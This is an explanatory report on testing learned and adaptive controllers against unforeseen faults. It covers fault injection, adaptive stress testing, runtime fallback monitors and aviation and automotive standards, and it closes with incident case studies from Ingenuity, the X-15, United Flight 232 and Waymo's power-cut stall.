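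Boeing's 2019 test of the 777X exposed a weakness in the fuselage, although the wings bent the most. Pulleys raised the wings by more than 28 feet, compared with about 9 feet at most in normal flight, and forced both ends of the fuselage downwards. Boeing also pressurised the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which this test does not usually require. At 1.48 times the limit load, the wings held but the skin under the fuselage buckled and burst. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X’s fuselage tears open in test* reports that the escaping air then blew out a passenger door, not a cargo door as early news stories had said.

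The rig exposed the weak point because it loaded the whole structure at once, so no engineer had to suspect that part of the fuselage beforehand. It could not have exposed a weakness that depends on conditions the rig does not reproduce, such as vibration or years of corrosion.

A structural test measures surplus strength only if it continues past the required load. The wings of the original 777 broke at 154% of the maximum expected load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. Boeing stopped the later test of the complete 787 at the required 150%, so that test shows only that the airframe met the requirement. According to *Static testing of a A400M complete structure*, the makers of that military transport continue until parts rupture because the built-in margin they measure can later allow a heavier or more capable version. A test of a learned controller that stops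 at the worst case in training likewise doesn't measure how much more the controller can tolerate.

Electronics manufacturers use a similar method called *highly accelerated life testing*. They put a few units in a chamber and expose them to increasing cold, heat, rapid temperature changes and vibration, first separately and then together. After each step they check whether the units still work. The *operating limit* is the stress at which a unit stops working but recovers once the stress is removed, and the *destruct limit* is the stress at which it fails for good. Engineers repair the failed part, strengthen the design and continue. A poor solder joint that would crack after years of use may crack within hours in the chamber, whether or not anyone had listed it as a hazard.

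The method finds only weaknesses that the applied stresses trigger, and these stresses may not trigger a software timing error. It also does not give a failure rate for ordinary service, because it tests few units under unrealistic conditions.

Testers could apply the same idea to a learned controller by increasing a general disturbance, such as delay on every sensor, and then removing it. Suppose a drone stays on course with delays up to 60 milliseconds, wanders off course with delays up to 90 but recovers when the delay is removed, and crashes at 100. Its operating limit is about 60 milliseconds and its destruct limit is between 90 and 100. The wider the gap between these limits, the more time a monitor or an operator might have to react to a growing fault.

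### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection tests a controller against specific faults. In software fault injection, testers place a small program between the controller and the simulated machine. The program can freeze a sensor reading at its last value, add a slow drift to it, hold back a message or ignore a motor command. Testers then measure how far the machine strays, whether it recovers and whether it reaches a safe state.

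The harm a fault does depends heavily on when it occurs. A frozen speed sensor does little harm on an empty road and a lot just before a car has to brake. In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues at the University of Illinois and the chip company NVIDIA published DriveFI, which uses a statistical model of a self-driving system to predict which faults, at which moments, would leave the car without enough room to stop. It found 561 safety-critical faults in two driving systems in less than four hours. Several weeks of random injection found none, so a long record of harmless random faults is weak evidence of robustness.

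After software tests, engineers move to *hardware-in-the-loop* testing. The real onboard computer runs the controller, while a simulator sends it sensor signals through real cables and receives its commands. Testers can unplug a cable, lower the supply voltage or flood the network with messages. This can reveal faults that the software simulation left out, such as the computer storing late messages and delivering them all at once, or restarting when a calculation takes too long. Adding real motors to the rig can expose further problems, such as the protective reflex that Khoshnazar and colleagues wanted to avoid triggering on their robot arm.

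Neither kind of injection covers a fault that nobody thinks to inject. But one injected fault can represent many causes, as with a stability margin, so testers can work through the possible effects on each signal without foreseeing their causes.

### A test matrix for a learned controller

A test matrix lists the faults to inject, with their severity, start time and duration. The one below would suit a quadrotor like Zhou and colleagues', whose training included losses of up to 50% of one rotor's thrust. A separate test team chooses the faults and keeps some secret from the people who train the policy.

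| Fault | Size | Onset | Duration | Secret? | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rotor | 30, 50, 60 or 70% of thrust lost | Take-off, level flight or sharp turn | Rest of flight | No | 12 |
| Lost commands | 5, 10, 20 or 40% of commands | Level flight or sharp turn | 1 second or rest of flight | No | 16 |
| Rotor that cuts in and out | 30, 50, 60 or 70% of thrust lost | Level flight or sharp turn | Pulses of 0.2 or 1 second | Yes | 16 |
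| Late position readings | 20, 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds | Level flight or sharp turn | 1 second or rest of flight | Yes | 16 |
| Gyroscope that reads too high | 2, 5, 10 or 20 degrees per second | Level flight or sharp turn | 1 second or rest of flight | Yes | 16 |
| Weak rotor and late readings together | 30 or 50% with 20 or 50 milliseconds | Level flight or sharp turn | Rest of flight | Yes | 8 |

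The matrix has 84 combinations. A simulator as fast as the one Zhou and colleagues used could run 100 ten-second flights for each combination, 8,400 in all, in a few seconds. Real flights would take about 1,400 hours at ten minutes each, including preparation. Testers would therefore simulate every combination and choose perhaps a dozen of the worst for real flights. Even in simulation, 100 flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three.

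The fault sizes tested include mild ones because a network that handles a severe fault can still fail at a milder one. The 70% loss of rotor thrust is close to the physical limit for level hover, so a crash at that level may be due to the hardware, while a crash at 30% would almost certainly be due to the policy. Short faults can be harder than permanent ones for an adaptive policy, because if it has just adjusted to a weak rotor, it may overcorrect when full thrust returns.

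A test team can use a secret fault only until the training team learns about it. If the training team then adds the fault to its simulator and trains a new policy, the next test measures performance on a familiar fault, so the test team has to choose another. Similarly, the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states that if a poor test result leads developers to change the data or the training, the old test set may no longer be valid, and they may need a new independent one.

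Separate lists of faults also give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Software inspectors sometimes make this estimate with a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose the training team lists 40 faults, the test team lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The training team has found 80% of the test team's faults. If it also found 80% of all faults, there are 40/0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different faults, so about four are missing. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to think of. Engineers with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things, so the true number of missing faults is probably higher.

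Specific tests can reveal weaknesses that an average score hides. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues tested policies for Overcooked, a game in which an agent cooks with a partner. They placed each agent in situations where the right behaviour was clear, such as having a partner who had stopped responding. No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. Training from more varied starting positions lowered the average reward but raised the test score. Training with a mixture of simulated partners raised the reward but left the test score about the same. This evidence comes from a game, but a designer of physical machines who compares policies by average reward could also miss such weaknesses.

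### Searching for the likeliest failure

A matrix contains only combinations that someone wrote down. *Adaptive stress testing* instead trains a second algorithm to make the controller fail. At each step, the algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. It earns a reward for causing a failure, but pays a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. In effect it looks for the sequence x₁, …, x_T that ends in failure and has the highest value of

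Σₜ ln p(xₜ),

where p(xₜ) is the probability, or probability density, of disturbance xₜ in the simulator.

If gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of z standard deviations carries a penalty of z²/2. A drone might crash after one gust of five standard deviations, for a penalty of 12.5, or after five consecutive gusts of two standard deviations, for a total of 10. The algorithm would report the five moderate gusts, whose probability density is about 12 times higher.

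However, the most likely sequence doesn't always belong to the most likely kind of failure. In any five gusts, the chance that at least one exceeds five standard deviations is about 1.4 in a million, while the chance that all five exceed two is 6 in a billion. A testing team should therefore use the search to find failures, then estimate separately how common each kind is.

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method for a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The method found sequences of ordinary-looking manoeuvres that ended in near collisions despite the system's advice. In 2018, Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They compared two search algorithms, and the one based on deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more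 likely to occur and needed fewer simulated runs to find them.

The search is well suited to finding failures caused by unusual combinations of known disturbances, including combinations nobody has imagined, but it can't introduce a new kind of disturbance. For example, if the simulator gives a late image a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity and the search will never use one.

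### Predicting failures without breaking robots

Building a realistic simulator for a robot that works from camera images can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) instead predicts the robot's success rate in difficult conditions without running it in them. The method starts from recordings of the robot working under normal conditions and uses software to change the lighting, the background or the objects on the table in the images. An anomaly detector then measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. The more often it raises an alarm, the lower the predicted success rate.

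The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve altered conditions. The predicted and real success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, a predicted rate of 50% could mean a real rate of about 31% or 69%. This is too imprecise for a safety case but good enough to choose which conditions to test first. Training on extra data from the conditions predicted to be worst raised success rates in those conditions by a factor of two to seven.

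Testers set the detector's alarm threshold using *conformal prediction*. They record its anomaly scores on many normal runs and choose a threshold that, for example, only 5% of normal runs would exceed. This controls the rate of false alarms as long as new normal runs resemble the recorded ones. It does not control the rate of missed faults, because that would require examples of the faults. Image editing also can't show how a robot would move with a stuck joint, so this form of red teaming applies mainly to changes in the robot's visual input.

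### Learning blind spots from people

Sometimes a policy cannot distinguish a dangerous situation from a harmless one. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. Its policy cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in that simulator would not help, and changing the policy's response would make it pull over for every large white car.

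In one method, a person either corrects the policy's actions or demonstrates the task. A second model learns from this feedback to identify *blind spots*, which are observations that match at least one real situation where the policy's action would be a costly mistake. Detecting a blind spot can then trigger a request for help.

The feedback is hard to interpret. If a policy encounters a large white vehicle 50 times and only three are ambulances, a person will approve its action 47 times, so a majority vote would label the observation safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues statistically estimate how misleading the labels are before combining them, and give rare mistakes more weight during training. Demonstrations are less informative than corrections, because a person may drive differently from the policy even when the policy's action would have been acceptable.

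In tests on two games, the method predicted blind spots better than the simpler methods it was compared with, and the policy could use the predictions to decide when to ask for help. Imperfect demonstrations improved the results in some ways, as they gave the model more varied labels. Performance was also sometimes better with an imperfect policy, and the model labelled more states as dangerous, which made the policy more cautious.

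This method comes closer than most to finding unknown unknowns, because the person only has to recognise a bad action, not predict the problem. But it assumes that blind spots are related to something the policy can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. It also works only if the problem occurs while someone is watching. A person might notice that a drone drifts after its camera clock slips, but perhaps not in time to correct a manoeuvre at racing speed.

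### Flying with simulated damage

NASA has tested adaptive controllers on two fighter jets by using software to imitate damage in flight. The first jet, a modified F-15, had a basic controller that used a model of the aeroplane to calculate how to move the control surfaces. A neural network added corrections when the aeroplane's response differed from the desired one. The network's weights changed during flight, unlike those of the quadrotor controller in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

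In one test, the software froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and also help with roll. With one frozen, a command to raise the nose also rolls the aeroplane. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, which requires constant small corrections. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the response in pitch, but the aeroplane became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse.

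Another test suddenly reduced the aeroplane's stability in pitch. Bosworth reported in 2008 that adaptation improved the stability margins and brought the aeroplane's response closer to the desired one. However, the network's weights kept changing as the aeroplane manoeuvred, so an engineer who had checked the controller could not assume that it would behave the same way a few minutes later.

In late 2013, NASA used an F/A-18 to test a much simpler adaptive algorithm for its Space Launch System rocket. The jet's computers made it respond in pitch like the rocket, and it flew dozens of simulated ascents. The algorithm multiplies the controller's total gain by a single number. It raises this number when the vehicle strays from its commanded direction and lowers it when it detects a rapid oscillation, such as the structure bending. When neither happens, the number returns towards 1, which restores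 the original controller.

The imposed problems included errors in the vehicle model, and bending or fuel movement that made the control loop unstable. In one set of tests, the engineers used a real vibration of the F/A-18's airframe, which they had identified from earlier flight data. They amplified it through the controller until the loop became unstable, and the adaptive algorithm then suppressed it in flight.

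The F/A-18 results are good evidence for designing protection around a fault's effects rather than its cause. The algorithm responds to oscillation whatever causes it, so it could help with a vibration that nobody had modelled. It can do much less about a fault that requires a different pattern of control, like the F-15's frozen stabilator. The F-15's network could make such changes, but it could also go wrong in more ways. The two programmes used different aircraft and faults, so they do not show which approach is better overall.

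Both programmes also simplified the damage. When software freezes a stabilator, the hydraulics and wiring still work and the tail stays intact, whereas a missile or a collision might damage all three. The tests were safe enough to fly because the pilots could switch from the experimental controller back to the standard one, but this depended on equipment that the simulated faults had left undamaged.

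### Fallback controllers and runtime monitors

Designers can also use a fallback controller in service. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a single policy robust to every expected change may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. With a fallback, the learned policy can be less conservative in ordinary operation, because a simple, trusted controller takes over if a monitor detects danger.

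*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system. Engineers calculate the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. Before each command from the neural network takes effect, a decision module checks whether it would take the machine out of this region within one time step. If so, the fallback takes control. In older designs, the fallback then stayed in control permanently. Phan and colleagues return control to the network once the danger has passed, and retrain the network in the meantime to make it less likely to repeat the mistake. They tested the design on a simulated rover driving among obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

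Because the monitor checks what the network does and not why, it also protects against mistakes that nobody predicted in the network itself. Faults in the machine are another matter. The rover's fallback simply brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2a).

At 10 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the rover needs 10 metres to stop, so the fallback must take over at least 10 metres from an obstacle. If worn brakes can produce only 3 m/s², the rover needs 16.7 metres, but the monitor still triggers the fallback at 10 metres. The rover then hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s even though the fallback works correctly, because the guarantee holds only if the brakes perform as the model assumes.

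Engineers could give the fallback the safety margin it needs by assuming the pessimistic deceleration of 3 m/s² from the start. The monitor would then intervene at 16.7 metres even with good brakes, which reduces performance on every trip. Alternatively, the system could measure its real deceleration each time it brakes and update the limit, which would work for gradual wear but not for brakes that fail suddenly.

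A fallback controller can also depend on the same sensors as the learned controller. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the machine's full state, but note that reconstructing it from past measurements is prone to error. If the rover's position reading is a tenth of a second late, the monitor places the rover a metre further from the obstacle than it is. A fallback that uses the same late reading can't correct the error. A quadrotor's fallback also needs the same rotors as the policy it replaces. Separate equipment helps, such as a parachute that works without the rotors, or a distance sensor with its own clock and power supply.

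Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs instead of dangerous states. They can react to a fault missing from the machine's model, but frequent false alarms would make them unusable. If a monitor checked a hundred readings a second and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about one false alarm a second. To reduce these, designers can require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response to a real fault.

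The fallback can also be a person. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They may misunderstand which mode the machine is in, stop paying attention after many uneventful hours, or lose the skills they need to take over. Unfamiliar faults make this worse, since the person has only a few seconds to work out what has happened.

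A fallback works best on a machine that can easily reach a safe state, such as a slow rover. A drone in the air can't easily reach one, so a fallback reduces its need for a robust policy only if the fallback is robust to the same fault.

### What current rules ask for

Some safety standards explicitly require developers to look for hazards they have not yet identified. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, applies to road vehicles and covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misidentifies a white lorry as sky. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Suggested methods include long road tests, randomised tests and searches in simulation. A separate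 standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware, so a learned controller that reacts badly to a weak motor may need to be assessed under both.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, but sets no fixed test or required mileage. Developers must also define measurements that would show if an assumption in the argument is wrong, and keep collecting them once the product is in service. When something unexpected happens in service, developers then revise the argument as well as the software.

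European aviation rules for machine learning are still being written, but EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets out what the agency expects from machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. Developers must define the range of conditions in which the model will operate, and the system must detect inputs outside that range. They must also verify that the model is stable throughout the range under anticipated disturbances such as sensor noise. To check robustness, they should also test inputs from outside the range and adversarial cases, which are not based on the requirements but could disrupt the model.

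The paper sets no minimum margin for any of these tests. Developers propose the acceptable levels, and the disturbances in the stability tests should represent the intended range. The stability tests are therefore closer to a structural test at the limit load than to one at 1.5 times that load. The tests outside the range could measure a safety margin, but the paper does not specify how far outside they should go. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, likewise finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but offers limited guidance on how to meet them.

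EASA also asks for a mathematical bound on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One of the bounds in the concept paper is

G < √[ (d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ],

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of model and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a d of 100,000, a million examples and a δ of 5%, the bound is about 0.55. A model with a 1% error rate in development could then have an error rate of up to 56% in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 355 million examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks. They also assume that operation draws on the same distribution as the training data, so even a tight bound would not apply to an unmodelled fault.

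The 2024 paper rules out systems that keep learning in operation, which would exclude the F-15's neural network. This restriction presumably does not exclude policies with memory but fixed weights, like the quadrotor's, although their behaviour also changes during a flight.

EASA's first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet issued its replies. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

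In June, EASA (2026) released the next version of the concept paper as a proposal, with comments due by 12 August. It includes reinforcement learning and considers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask developers whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect unexpected behaviour once the system is in use.

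## What happened when systems in service met unforeseen faults

Machines in service also develop faults that no test covered, and investigators can often work out afterwards what failed, how the controller responded and which part of the design affected the outcome. Few published reports describe a hardware fault in a machine run by a learned controller, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of controller.

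| Case | Controller | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity, sixth flight, 2021 | Conventional | Wrong timestamps on camera images | Landed about 5 metres from its target |
| Ingenuity, last flight, 2024 | Conventional | Too few ground features to track | Hard landing, broken rotor blades |
| X-15 no. 1, June 1967 | Human pilot with conventional damping | Total electrical failure | Landed safely |
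| X-15 no. 3, November 1967 | Human pilot with adaptive control | Electrical disturbance, then a spin | Broke up, pilot died |
| United Airlines Flight 232, 1989 | Human pilots, using engine thrust | Loss of all hydraulic power | Crash landing, 184 of 296 people survived |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Learned, with remote human support | Power cut across a third of a city | Cars stalled and blocked traffic |
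| Waymo, recall of June 2026 | Learned, with remote human support | Closed freeway work zones | At least 13 entries |

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

Engineers designed the controller of NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter using conventional methods. On 22 May 2021, the helicopter was due to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second, take pictures over another 15 metres, and then fly 50 metres northeast to land. In NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, chief pilot Håvard Grip explains what went wrong.

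The helicopter measured its own acceleration and rotation, and its computer added up these measurements to estimate position, speed and orientation. The controller adjusted its commands 500 times a second. Small errors build up in such estimates, so the software corrected them using a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. It used each picture's timestamp to predict where known features of the ground should appear at that moment, and treated any difference between their predicted and actual positions as an error in its estimates.

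About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one picture. Every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp, so the software compared it with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected errors that did not exist. The helicopter began to change speed and tilt back and forth by more than 20 degrees, and its power use spiked. Spaceflight Now's *Mars helicopter ‘muscles through’ navigation glitch on sixth flight* gives the planned flight time as 140 seconds, so more than half the flight remained.

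Even timestamps wrong by one picture interval, a thirtieth of a second, could have this effect. At 4 metres per second, the helicopter moves 13 cm in that time. If it is also tilting at 40 degrees a second, the camera turns by 1.3 degrees, which shifts its view of the ground 10 metres below by another 23 cm. Faster swings therefore produce larger false errors, and correcting those can cause more swinging.

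The helicopter still landed within about 5 metres of its target. Grip partly credits its stability margin, because the engineers had designed the controller to tolerate significant errors, including timing errors like those caused by the lost picture, though they had not foreseen the loss itself. The fault probably used up most of the margin, because the swings continued for as long as the software used the pictures.

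The motors also had to carry out the controller's commands. At a tilt of 20 degrees, a helicopter needs about 6% more thrust to hold its height, and reversing each swing takes further effort. Ingenuity's rotors, actuators and power system had enough spare capacity for both.

A helicopter that touches down while swinging by 20 degrees could still tip over. Ingenuity avoided this because its software stops using the camera in the last part of the descent. The engineers designed it that way to keep the motion estimates smooth near the ground, not to protect against bad timestamps. Once the software stopped using the pictures, the helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and landed at its intended speed.

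Grip's account does not measure how much each of these features contributed, and nobody has tested the same fault in flight with a smaller stability margin or weaker motors. The helicopter probably needed both the stability margin and the spare power to stay in the air, while the camera decision mattered mainly for the landing.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short hop. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation software could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the surface and had stopped communicating.

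Several explanations fit the data. In the one the investigators consider most likely, navigation errors caused the helicopter to land with too much sideways speed. It hit the slope of a sand ripple and tilted so abruptly that the load on its four blades exceeded their design limits and snapped them all. Grip told SpaceNews that the root cause was visually bland terrain, possibly combined with steep local slopes.

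A stability margin cannot replace missing information. On the sixth flight, the helicopter flew without the camera only for the final part of the descent. On the last flight, it may have lacked reliable camera corrections for about 12 seconds. A one-degree error in its tilt estimate would have caused part of Mars's gravity to register as sideways acceleration, and its speed estimate would have drifted by about 0.8 metres per second over those 12 seconds.

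Featureless ground was a known limit of the design rather than a new kind of event. The engineers had built the navigation system for flat, well-textured ground, and NASA had planned no more than five flights over 30 days. The helicopter lasted almost three years, so most of its parts were far more durable than the plan required. But the longer mission also took it to steep, smooth sand, where its navigation system had much less margin.

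### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aeroplane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. One of the three aircraft, X-15 no. 3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It changed its own gains during flight, making its response to an error stronger or weaker, but it was not a learned controller.

Control surfaces have little effect in very thin air, so the X-15 needed a much higher gain at high altitude than lower down. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 found a suitable gain without air measurements. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and was designed to keep the gain at that level. This gave the strongest usable response but left almost no upper gain margin.

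The MH-96 controller worked well on most of the 65 flights that one X-15 made with it. During re-entry, it damped out unwanted motion earlier than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s. In a simulator, pilots found the handling acceptable even after engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aeroplane without the MH-96.

The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and their speed was limited. A large pitch command could use all of that speed, leaving none for roll. Large commands could also mask the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to set the gain, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. On two flights, the aeroplane briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

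The fatal flight took place on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing in a wingtip experiment disturbed the aeroplane's electrical system. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to the flight. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported two warning lights. The aeroplane then began to drift to the right, and Adams probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. Ground controllers kept reporting that the flight looked good.

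About three minutes after the arcing began, Adams reported a spin. Half a minute later, the aeroplane came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. After another seven seconds, the MH-96 began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. Seventeen seconds after that, the aeroplane started to break up, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations created the loads that destroyed the aeroplane. But the MH-96 did not start the emergency. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. Adams could probably also have prevented the oscillations by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control.

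Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, argue that a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aeroplane. They simulated an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aeroplane went into a spin and crashed with a reconstruction of the MH-96, but recovered and completed its manoeuvre with their own controller, which takes account of the limits of the control surfaces. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

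The simulation doesn't support a claim that broad. The equations of the modern controller already include a loss of control effectiveness, so the simulation tested that controller on a kind of fault it was designed for. The real disturbance also affected the instruments and distracted the pilot. The simulated aeroplane with the MH-96 never recovered from its spin, but the real one did.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That does not show whether adaptation made the X-15 more or less safe. The three aircraft made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96. If every flight had been equally dangerous, the chance of the only fatal accident happening on one of those 65 would still have been about one in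 three.

Five months earlier, the X-15 no. 1 had survived a complete electrical failure. *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1992) describes how both of its auxiliary power units shut down at Mach 4, so the aircraft also lost all hydraulic pressure. The pilot, Pete Knight, restarted one unit but not its generator. Using one hydraulic system and small steam rockets mechanically linked to the control stick, he coasted to at least 170,000 feet, re-entered the atmosphere, turned around and landed on a dry lake.

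Dana, who also flew the X-15, concludes that designers of a new hypersonic aeroplane should keep every margin they can, even if that reduces performance. Dana expected some engineers to object that an aeroplane meant for orbit could not carry the extra weight. Knight's flight does not settle that dispute, because one flight on which the margin was useful does not show how much it reduced performance on the others.

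### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner burst at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) traces the failure to a defect in a titanium disk, from which a crack had grown over the disk's life. The aeroplane had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. Engine fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the burst tore away parts of the third, so the pilots could no longer move any of the control surfaces.

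The manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control so unlikely that pilots needed no procedure for it. Such a judgement can come from treating failures as independent, which ignores the possibility that one burst engine can disable all three hydraulic systems at once. If each system had a one in 100,000 chance of failing on a given flight, and the failures were independent, all three would fail on only one flight in a million billion.

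Engine bursts were already a known kind of event. Industry records listed 203 relevant cases from 1976 to 1983 in which parts had escaped from an engine, and about one in eight caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft. The designers had not foreseen where this engine's fragments could go or what they would hit. The NTSB concluded that the manufacturer should have protected the hydraulic systems better.

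The pilots controlled the aeroplane with its two wing engines, using more thrust on one side to turn and changing the total thrust to climb or descend. Without working control surfaces, the aeroplane rose and sank about once every 60 seconds. A change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, or a third to two thirds of that cycle. A correction could therefore take effect when the aeroplane was already moving the other way and make the oscillation worse.

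An off-duty training pilot travelling as a passenger operated the throttles, and the crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure. They could not slow to a normal landing speed because the damage had fixed the speed at which the aeroplane balanced. It came down at about 215 knots, hit the ground right wing first, broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, including one who died a month later.

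Other DC-10 pilots tried to land with the same damage in a simulator. They could control speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent separately, but controlling all of them together was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aeroplane safely on a runway, and that training would not have helped. It said the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

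The engines provided the spare control, although their designers had not intended them for steering, and the crew worked out how to use them without a procedure. This is a good example of people adapting to an unforeseen fault, but the crew had far more time than someone taking over a racing drone or a car would have. Even so, the remaining control was enough to reach the airport but not to land safely.

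After the accident, the FAA required changes to the DC-10's hydraulic systems so that a burst tail engine would not disable them all. The NTSB also recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power. It saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis rely heavily on learned neural networks and have no driver on board, but remote staff can answer a car's requests for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

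According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars' software already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power cut. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that a choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer, and Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

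A Waymo director gave a similar explanation at a city hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped early in the blackout, but requests increasingly overloaded the remote staff as the outage continued into the evening.

A modest increase in demand can overwhelm a support team. A team of 20 people who each answer one request a minute can keep up with 18 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour the newest request waits 15 minutes. A company can staff for average demand if cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut affects many cars at once.

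The immediate limit therefore seems to have been the human support. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. However, the cars' software determined how often they needed help. Waymo's remedy includes giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer checks will reduce the load on staff, but some of those checks presumably prevented mistakes.

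Stopping can be a safe fallback for one car but cause problems when a whole fleet does it. An analysis by Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others, and that clearing them could be difficult if remote staff treat each car as independent. Stalled cars also blocked emergency crews and public transport, according to Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that emergency staff at least once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

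The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could stop in place during an earthquake or fire if they lost contact with remote staff. Hiring more staff would not help if the cars could not reach them. Remote support needs to keep working during the emergency that makes it necessary, just as a fallback controller needs to work without the sensor that has failed.

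### The 2026 recall

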